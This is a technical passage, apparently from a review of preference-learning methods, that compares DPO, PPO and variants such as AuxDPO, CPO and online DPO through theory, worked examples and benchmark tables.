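| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
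| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test was unchanged. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score the resulting text as confident. Agreement with the user did not change significantly, so penalising length increased one related feature, confidence, but not all of them.

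Substitution can happen only if the corrected feature is correlated with others that the reward also favours, and training is strong enough to exploit them. Developers miss the harm when they check the correction on a fixed set of responses, because the policy produces different ones afterwards. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response is known. In their construction, changing only the reference model changes the outcome, while the test data and the reward stay the same.

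Measuring the policy's own responses before and after the correction separates the cases, as long as the measurements include true quality and the other features. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none for which all of this was reported. The theory also covers implicit rewards, so a length correction in DPO carries the same risk in principle. How often it does harm there is less clear, because the training experiment used a separate reward model.

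### What to log and when to stop

The loss, the margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs are easy to record and can help find software errors, but they can't be used to tell which version of the policy is best. It is more useful to measure the preferred and rejected responses separately or to examine new samples from the policy.

| Quantity | Measured on | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of preferred and dispreferred responses, recorded separately | Held-out pairs | Both fall steeply while the margin grows |
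| Logarithm of the pair's combined probability | Held-out pairs | A steady decline, which means unseen responses are gaining |
| Lowest token log-ratio in each preferred response | Held-out pairs | The fall is spread over many tokens and not confined to a few |
| Square root of the KL divergence | New samples from the policy | It keeps rising after quality has levelled off |
| Win rate against a fixed set of answers | New samples | It falls below an earlier version's |
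| Length, expressed confidence, factual accuracy and agreement with the user | New samples | One of them shifts without a gain in quality |
| Refusals of unsafe and of harmless requests | New samples | Either rate moves in the wrong direction |

Cho and colleagues tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and saw it decline under DPO but stay high under their bounded loss. Recording this probability takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes both terms. Measuring the KL divergence takes more, because the stored log-probabilities cover only the recorded responses and the reference model has to score the new samples.

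The first evaluation should come well before a quarter of the first pass through the data, because a weakly penalised run may already be at its best by then. When the win rate is near 50%, its margin of error is about six percentage points with 256 prompts and about three with a thousand, so one slightly lower result is not a reason to stop. It is reasonable to stop after two or three results clearly below the best one. If the peak comes very early, a higher $\beta$ or a lower learning rate is worth trying before a different loss.

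A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is not enough reason to stop a run if the policy's new answers are still improving. If those answers are getting worse, or refusals are disappearing, the first thing to check is the preference pairs whose two responses are nearly identical.

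## When the single loss misses the reward-maximising policy

More preference pairs would not remove every difference between DPO and the two-stage procedure. Even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO is certain to reach the policy with the highest penalised reward only if the model being trained can represent that policy and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on how well the reference model ranks the responses.

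Preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model matter less for this comparison, because the two-stage procedure fits its reward model with the same loss. Both procedures therefore have the same error as long as their networks are unrestricted.

### Projection onto realisable rewards

A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can express only some reward functions as implicit rewards. These realisable rewards form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions, and the true reward usually lies off that surface.

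Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO does in that case. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $P_r$ the Bradley–Terry probability under a reward $r$, and $n$ the number of times labellers compared a given pair. DPO's implicit reward is then the solution of

$$\min_{r\,\in\,\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

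where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of realisable rewards. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, and the counts decide which point on the surface is nearest. If the true reward is realisable, the distance is zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise a better fit to one pair means a worse fit to another, and the pairs that labellers saw most often take priority. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

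The two-stage procedure doesn't have this problem if its reward model is accurate. Its second stage maximises the penalised reward over the policies the network can express, so it finds the best of them even when the unrestricted optimum isn't among them.

### A policy with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which the projection goes badly wrong. The responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, as in the earlier running example, but the reference model now gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter:

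$$\pi_\theta\;\propto\;(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1)$$

Raising $\theta$ makes A more probable and B less probable, and lowering it does the opposite. At $\theta=0$, the expected reward is 1. At $\theta=0.5$, the probabilities are 0.507, 0.186 and 0.307, and the expected reward falls to 0.88. At $\theta=-0.5$, A and B swap probabilities, and the expected reward rises to 1.20.

Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. The implicit gap between A and C is therefore $\beta\theta$, and the true gap is 1, so fitting only the comparisons of A with C would give $\beta\theta = 1$. Fitting only those of A with B would give −0.5, and fitting only those of B with C would give −2. The labels that favour A over C are correct, but this policy can raise A relative to C only by lowering B, the best response.

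Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, if labellers compare A with B as often as B with C, $\theta$ becomes positive once they compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. The table shows results at $\beta=1$. The DPO and AuxDPO parameters come from Gopalan and colleagues' runs, and the last row is the exact maximum of the penalised objective.

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
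|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Two-stage optimum | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely one and leaves the policy worse than before training. The construction uses exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so neither scarce data nor poor optimisation explains this. Switching to IPO or DPO-Positive doesn't fix the problem, since both reached $\theta=0.10$ and an expected reward of 0.969 on the same counts.

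How far the single loss misses the reward-maximising policy depends heavily on where the comparisons come from. When the reward gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly straight over the relevant range. If labellers also compare responses sampled from the reference model, the projection becomes a least-squares fit weighted by that model's probabilities, and under a strong KL penalty its solution coincides with the two-stage optimum. In the example, dividing all three rewards by ten and using equal counts gives a $\theta$ of about −0.05 under both procedures. The reversal occurs only when the comparisons differ greatly from the reference model's output, as they often do in public preference datasets.

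### AuxDPO

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose relies on the fact that the second stage ignores part of the reward. In the example, under a strong penalty, the two-stage optimum is approximately

$$\theta^*=\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{2\beta}$$

The reward of C does not appear, because moving $\theta$ slightly away from zero shifts probability between A and B and leaves the probability of C almost unchanged. Reward functions that differ only in the reward of C therefore lead to the same policy.

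AuxDPO adds an auxiliary number $\delta$ for each response in the data, which can absorb the part of the true reward that has no effect on the two-stage solution. In the example, $\delta$ can move C up or down relative to A and B. The comparisons with C then no longer constrain $\theta$, and the comparisons of A with B set it to −0.5 whatever the counts. For a dataset of $N$ pairs, with $u_i$ the ordinary DPO margin of pair $i$, the loss is

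$$-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(u_i+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2$$

where $g_{w,i}$ and $g_{l,i}$ are the gradients of the reference model's log-probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Without the second term, the auxiliary numbers could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. The term keeps them from imitating any change that a small movement of the parameters could make.

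The guarantee for AuxDPO holds only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. In the table, AuxDPO gets only halfway to the two-stage optimum at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=10$, the exact optimum is −0.053 and AuxDPO gives −0.050.

A large language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs, so the gradients are normally linearly independent. In that case, the constraint holds exactly only when every auxiliary number is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the constraint as a soft penalty within each batch and artificially keep the auxiliary numbers away from zero. Their theorem doesn't cover this approximation, which is the version they ran on large models.

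It still did well in their tests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback or part of MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

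AuxDPO also clearly outperformed DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits their explanation, because a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro when a 1-billion-parameter Llama was trained on UltraFeedback. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO. The comparison did not include the two-stage procedure, so it shows that AuxDPO produced a better policy but not that it came closer to the two-stage optimum.

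### When the reward model is the limited one

A separate reward model can also be too simple to represent the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs better in each case, given unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Result |
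|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both procedures reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | The two-stage procedure finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum, and the two-stage procedure can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

Their example for a limited policy amounts to the one-parameter policy above, with a reward of 1 for both A and B and 0 for C. People prefer A to C as often as they prefer B to C, so the two sets of labels push $\theta$ equally in opposite directions, and DPO stays at the reference model however large the rewards are. The second stage can do better by giving nearly all the probability to either A or B. At $\beta=0.1$, the best available policy has a value of 0.89, while DPO's has 0.67. The gap exists only when the penalty is weak, because for $\beta$ above one third the best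 available policy is also the reference model.

The result reverses when the reward model is restricted instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit to the labels then gives all three responses the same reward, so the second stage cannot raise the reward and returns the reference model, which has a value of 0.67. DPO reaches the true optimum, which has a value of 0.96.

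Collecting new comparisons from the current policy doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues found a numerical example where online DPO reached the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient approximate that of the penalised reward. But when the reward model and the policy had the same limits, online DPO could beat both procedures, because it fitted the reward on responses the current policy was likely to produce.

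Which case describes real language models? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is the more likely of the two to fall short at a given size. A reward model only has to score a finished response. The optimal policy has to choose each token in light of how the response may continue, which means representing

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

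for every partial response $y_{\le t}$. The average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete the text, so even a simple reward can produce a complicated target.

That complication can also raise the amount of data DPO needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the first token's contribution to the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity to keep its error at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. In DPO the continuation term spreads the dependence over all $d$ features, so the error is at least of order $d/n$. These rates show an advantage for the reward model only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$. If ten of 1,000 features matter, this threshold is about 14,500 comparisons, ignoring constants. For larger datasets the bounds don't show which procedure is better.

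Small experiments agree with the theory. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The two-stage procedure beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the true reward was available. Online DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted and only the last block and output layer of the reward model could change. In a separate test with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data shrank.

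They also attribute DPO's win in the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. This can be only part of the explanation, since DPO won that experiment even when PPO used the true reward.

### Coverage

A policy that can express the optimum may still miss it if nobody compares the responses it moves towards. In reinforcement learning theory, coverage describes how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use two versions of the condition, both for pairs sampled from the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

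$$\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is below a given limit, and the constant may depend on that limit.

A reference model satisfies the global condition if it gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$. The uniform reference model in the one-parameter example satisfies it with $C=3$. Language models formally satisfy it because they never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but long responses can have probabilities so small that they require $C$ to be above $10^{60}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

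Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimum, while local coverage is enough for the two-stage procedure. This is because reinforcement learning penalises drift on the policy's own samples, while the DPO loss has no penalty for moving probability to responses outside the data. If the reference model never produces such a response, the policy's divergence from it is infinite. Collecting more pairs from the same source reduces under-determination from a finite dataset, but it doesn't fix this problem because those pairs will never include the missing response.

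Local coverage is also a substantive assumption. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the reference model can still make a response up to $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$ times as probable as the reference model does. For a divergence of 1 and a response that the policy gives 10% of the time, this factor can reach about 22,000. Their guarantee for the two-stage procedure is useful only if the actual factor is much smaller.

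Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) is a practical remedy that keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. It needs no new labels, reward model or critic. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate and lower KL divergence than DPO, and it also did better on general chat benchmarks.

Gopalan and colleagues raise two objections to coverage as an explanation of DPO's failures. They note that Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a realisable reward can be close to the true one while its policy is far from the reference model, but not that DPO training would ever produce that reward. They also argue that global coverage is insufficient, because DPO fails in the one-parameter example even though $C$ is only 3.

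The second objection needs a qualification. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model, and a uniform reference model would produce each pair equally often. With equal counts, DPO improves the policy but still leaves it below the best available one, at 1.11 against 1.15. In Shi and colleagues' symmetric example, the gap under uniform sampling is wider, at 0.67 against 0.89. Good coverage therefore can't make up for a policy that can't express the reward.

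### Reference models that rank the worse response higher

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. They argued that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. Meng and colleagues found much the same pattern in average log-probabilities.

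Yang and colleagues turned this concern into a claim about equivalence. Write $\Delta_\pi$ for $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives

$$\Delta_{\pi^*}=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

They state that DPO and the two-stage procedure optimise the same objective if and only if $\Delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair, meaning that the optimal policy ranks the preferred response higher.

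For a pair with a reference log-ratio of −3, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the reference model makes the worse response about 20 times as probable as the better one, although 73.1% of people prefer the better one. The reward adds $1/0.5=2$ to the log-ratio, so $\Delta_{\pi^*}=-1$. The optimal policy therefore still makes the worse response 2.7 times as probable as the better one, and the condition fails.

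DPO nevertheless gives the same answer as the two-stage procedure. If labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. The margin here is $0.5\,(\Delta_\pi+3)$, which equals 1 when $\Delta_\pi=-1$. The derivation substitutes a difference between two log-ratios, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this substitution holds whatever the sign of either.

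They reach a different result in their proof of the "only if" part because they count each pair as labelled in one direction only. Raising $\Delta_\pi$ above the two-stage optimum then always lowers the loss, so DPO has no finite optimum. But the same argument applies to a pair with a reference log-ratio of +3, which satisfies their condition. The two-stage optimum for that pair is 5, and raising $\Delta_\pi$ to 6 also lowers the loss. The proof therefore describes the problem of unanimous preferences that motivated IPO, which does not depend on how the reference model ranks the responses.

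Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the two-stage optimum favours the worse response in such cases, and describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. The misranking therefore comes from the objective that both methods share. A developer who finds it unacceptable can start from a better reference model or weaken the penalty. In the example, any $\beta$ below one third makes the optimal policy rank the pair correctly.

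In this case, the implicit reward at the optimum orders the pair correctly, with a margin of 1, but the policy is still more likely to write the worse response. Someone monitoring DPO can therefore see high implicit-reward accuracy when ranking accuracy is low.

It also shows why large ranking errors take long to correct even when all the labels agree. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however badly the reference model ranks it. In the example, the margin must reach 1.5 before the two responses are equally probable, and by then the weight has fallen to 0.18. For a reference log-ratio of −47 at $\beta=0.1$, the margin must reach 4.7, where the weight is below 0.01.

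Log-ratios of that size are common. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on a public preference dataset with $\beta=0.1$, Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.7 in the reference log-ratios, and their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs. The average correction from the reward was only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that small means people prefer the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. Rescaling them might not change the result much, since a gap of 1 would still add only 10 to the log-ratio. Much of the spread may come from differences in response length.

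### Constrained Preference Optimization

To correct the ranking, Yang and colleagues add a term to the shared objective that rewards the policy for a higher log-ratio on the labelled pairs, with weight $\gamma$. The resulting method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), shares its abbreviation with an earlier method called contrastive preference optimisation. It makes the margin $u$ exceed a required lead:

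$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(u-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the reference probabilities in the example are 0.02 and 0.4. With $\gamma=0.02$, the required lead is 1.05. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the margin at the optimum rises from 1 to 2.05 and the log-ratio from −1 to 1.1. The policy now ranks the pair correctly because it has moved past the optimum of the original objective. CPO therefore replaces the shared objective rather than restoring an equivalence that DPO had lost.

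The formula is also hard to apply as written, because whole responses have such small probabilities that the required lead would be enormous. The experiments used $\gamma=0.25$, so the probabilities were presumably rescaled somehow.

In those experiments, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, compared with 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The AlpacaEval gains are small. On Arena-Hard, CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's.

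Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. CPO clearly performs better from a poor starting model, but the damaged model served as both the reference and the initial policy, so the test can't separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad start. The test also left out the two-stage procedure, which would have faced the same penalty for moving away from the damaged model.

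## Whether to keep a separate reward model

Whether a developer should keep a separate reward model depends on whether the reward model or the policy is more limited, and on how well the preference data cover the policy's output. Theory can't settle the question, so researchers have trained models both ways. PPO has outperformed DPO in most of these experiments, often by a modest margin. But PPO fits a reward model, trains on fresh samples and updates the policy in a different way, so the results don't show which of these differences caused the gap.

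### PPO against DPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) traced part of this discrepancy to how people ran PPO. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts after supervised fine-tuning. A basic PPO run reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the solve rate to 44.4%. The moving reference also loosens the KL penalty over time, so this version of PPO no longer optimises quite the same objective as DPO.

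The table compares the improved PPO with DPO and with iterated DPO, in which a reward model or a set of program tests labels new responses. For dialogue, the score comes from a reward model not used in training. Helpfulness is measured relative to a publicly released model.

| Test and model | Fine-tuned | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
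| Safe responses, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of the dialogue models, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% to 28%.

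DPO needed extra fine-tuning and data filtering to reach a high safety rate. When it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset first raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though helpfulness fell. PPO reached 99.5% from the original model without these steps, so it was much less affected by a mismatch between the starting model and the data.

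The programming results provide little evidence about learned reward models, because PPO's reward was whether the program passed its tests. The DPO run on CodeContests also failed completely, producing meaningless code, so the 22-point gap probably overstates the difference between working versions of the two methods. With the 7-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning did slightly better than PPO on APPS, although the paper's abstract describes PPO as better in all cases.

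*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the algorithms on a wider range of skills. Every run started from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and used one of five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs taken from each. DPO trained directly on the pairs, while PPO used prompts from the same data and a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from one dataset of votes by chatbot users, on which DPO lowered safety scores more than PPO did. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm, since DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

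Better reward models improved the trained policy only slightly. Ivison and colleagues tested each reward model by sampling 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest score. Moving from a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the gain from this selection from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But when they used the larger reward model for PPO training, the policy's overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results on school mathematics.

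A separate reward model is useful in practice because it can score answers to prompts that have no preference data. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. DPO can't use such prompts until a person or a model has labelled pairs of answers to them.

### The effect of fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both offline and online training so that the algorithm would not differ. The offline runs trained on recorded pairs. The online runs sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model fitted to the same recorded labels chose the winners. To have a known standard of quality, they used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human labellers. It relabelled all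 the recorded pairs and judged the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

On all four datasets, online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was also higher. Poor tuning of the offline method probably doesn't explain the gap, because the offline runs covered several learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used only one configuration.

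They then saved every pair from an online run and used the collection as offline data. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on the same pairs in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline data on most of the datasets. Light shuffling did no harm. Performance seems to depend on each pair resembling what the policy would write at that point in training, and a wide range of responses is not enough by itself.

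Offline training improved the win rate only slightly when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, even though that policy was much better than the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that fresh samples help more when the policy has to move further. They clearly helped in an artificial task that rewarded shorter responses, where the starting model almost never wrote the best response. They made little difference in another artificial task, where the best response had the dataset's average length, which the starting model already produced often.

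Online DPO with labels from a reward model did better than PPO and ordinary DPO on the task that rewarded short responses. When the starting model already wrote good responses, all the methods performed about equally. The tasks are simple, but the results show that a developer can get the benefits of a reward model and fresh samples without PPO.

### Why the two routes should agree

The advantage of online training is surprising because both routes start from the same labels. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two-stage procedure and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and both are optimised exactly.

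The reward model minimises the same loss as DPO over the same set of functions, so the reward it learns is the implicit reward of DPO's policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so reinforcement learning on the learned reward returns the policy that DPO found. The result doesn't depend on how many preference pairs there are or which responses they cover. If several policies minimise the loss equally well, DPO and reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning have the same set of solutions. The version with a reference model also assumes that the policy network can express those solutions.

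Xu and colleagues had proved that DPO has all of PPO's solutions and some others, which looks like the opposite result. In their example, the extra solution moves probability to a response that has exactly zero probability under the reference model, so its implicit reward is undefined. If every reference probability is positive, a reward model can overrate the same unseen response, and exact reinforcement learning will then also move probability to it. The two theorems therefore don't conflict for ordinary language models.

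Information theory makes the advantage of two-stage training even more surprising. The reward model learns only from the recorded pairs, so its scores can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do. Sampling new text from the policy doesn't add any human judgements.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, to see where the theorem fails in practice. They used about 92,900 preference pairs and ran DPO in both arms, with the same learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and had one extra linear layer.

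In the offline arm, the policy trained on the human pairs. In the online arm, it generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The policy generated all its summaries before training began, so this was one round of iterated DPO rather than continuous sampling. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs per method.

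Online DPO won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the human pairs did. The improved policy scored better on a combined measure of fit to the data and KL divergence, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgments of the summaries.

However, the two arms differed in two details. Each online pair contained the best and worst of 25 summaries, which may give a clearer contrast than a typical human comparison. The online runs also rescaled the model's outputs to match the low sampling temperature of 0.1, which changes the size of the log-ratios in the loss. Swamy and colleagues present the training data as the only difference and don't test either detail separately.

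### Explanations that fall short

One explanation is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has shown how such samples help when their labels come from a model trained on the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. But this argument is about information, and a real optimiser may still learn more easily from pairs that resemble the policy's current output.

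Another possible explanation for the gap is that DPO lacks a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which Song and colleagues identified as its weakness under poor coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but adding the penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap in earlier work. In their own experiments, online DPO outperformed offline DPO even though both used the same form of regularisation. SimPO, which has no explicit penalty of this kind, also does well on several benchmarks.

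Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Both arms used the same optimiser, so any such advantage would have to come from the data. Extra examples can sometimes make a solution easier to find even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers had the policy summarise additional posts, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs, but the win rate hardly changed.

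Reward models might make better use of varied data. Most human pairs in this dataset came from a mixture of models, so to test this the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose between them. With the narrower data, online DPO did only about as well as offline DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model, but it still brought an improvement when it started from the offline DPO policy.

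Swamy and colleagues emphasise the improvement, which shows that a reward model doesn't need varied data to be useful. The tie is just as important, because relabelling fresh samples from the policy's starting model no longer helped once the offline pairs came from that model too. That supports Tang and colleagues' view that the source of the responses matters, although cleaner labels from GPT-4o may also have helped the offline run.

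The last of these explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The evidence supports this, but reward models were already better on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. Their better performance on unfamiliar text may follow from this, which leaves open why they learn the preferences better in the first place.

### Judging as an easier task than writing

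Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. They illustrate this with a maze. A reward model only has to learn that a path should reach the goal without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough for that. But a policy must learn which way to turn at every junction, and the examples may not cover them all.

In their account, training tends to find a simple reward model when a simple one fits the preferences. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy for that reward. Together, the two stages search only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. When there is too little data to determine the policy everywhere, the smaller search is more likely to find the right policy.

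They prove a second theorem to support this. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of simple rewards and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the set of policies that are optimal for one of them. If the policy network can express the optimum exactly, and the implicit reward of the best-fitting policy is itself among the simple rewards, the two-stage procedure returns

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\,\in\,\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})}\mathcal{L}(\pi)$$

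where $\mathcal{L}$ is the logistic loss on the preference pairs. DPO would reach the same policy if someone could restrict it to this set, but nobody knows how to do that without fitting a simple reward first. The theorem doesn't say how many pairs the restriction saves. The two-token task of Shi and colleagues gives rates for one constructed case.

This also resolves the conflict with the equivalence theorem. The two networks may be able to express the same rewards but still learn different ones from limited data. A reward that is simple for a network with a single output can be complicated for one that has to express it through token probabilities.

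Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is simple. When they used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This fits their account, but noise in the labels may also limit how much a larger reward model can gain.

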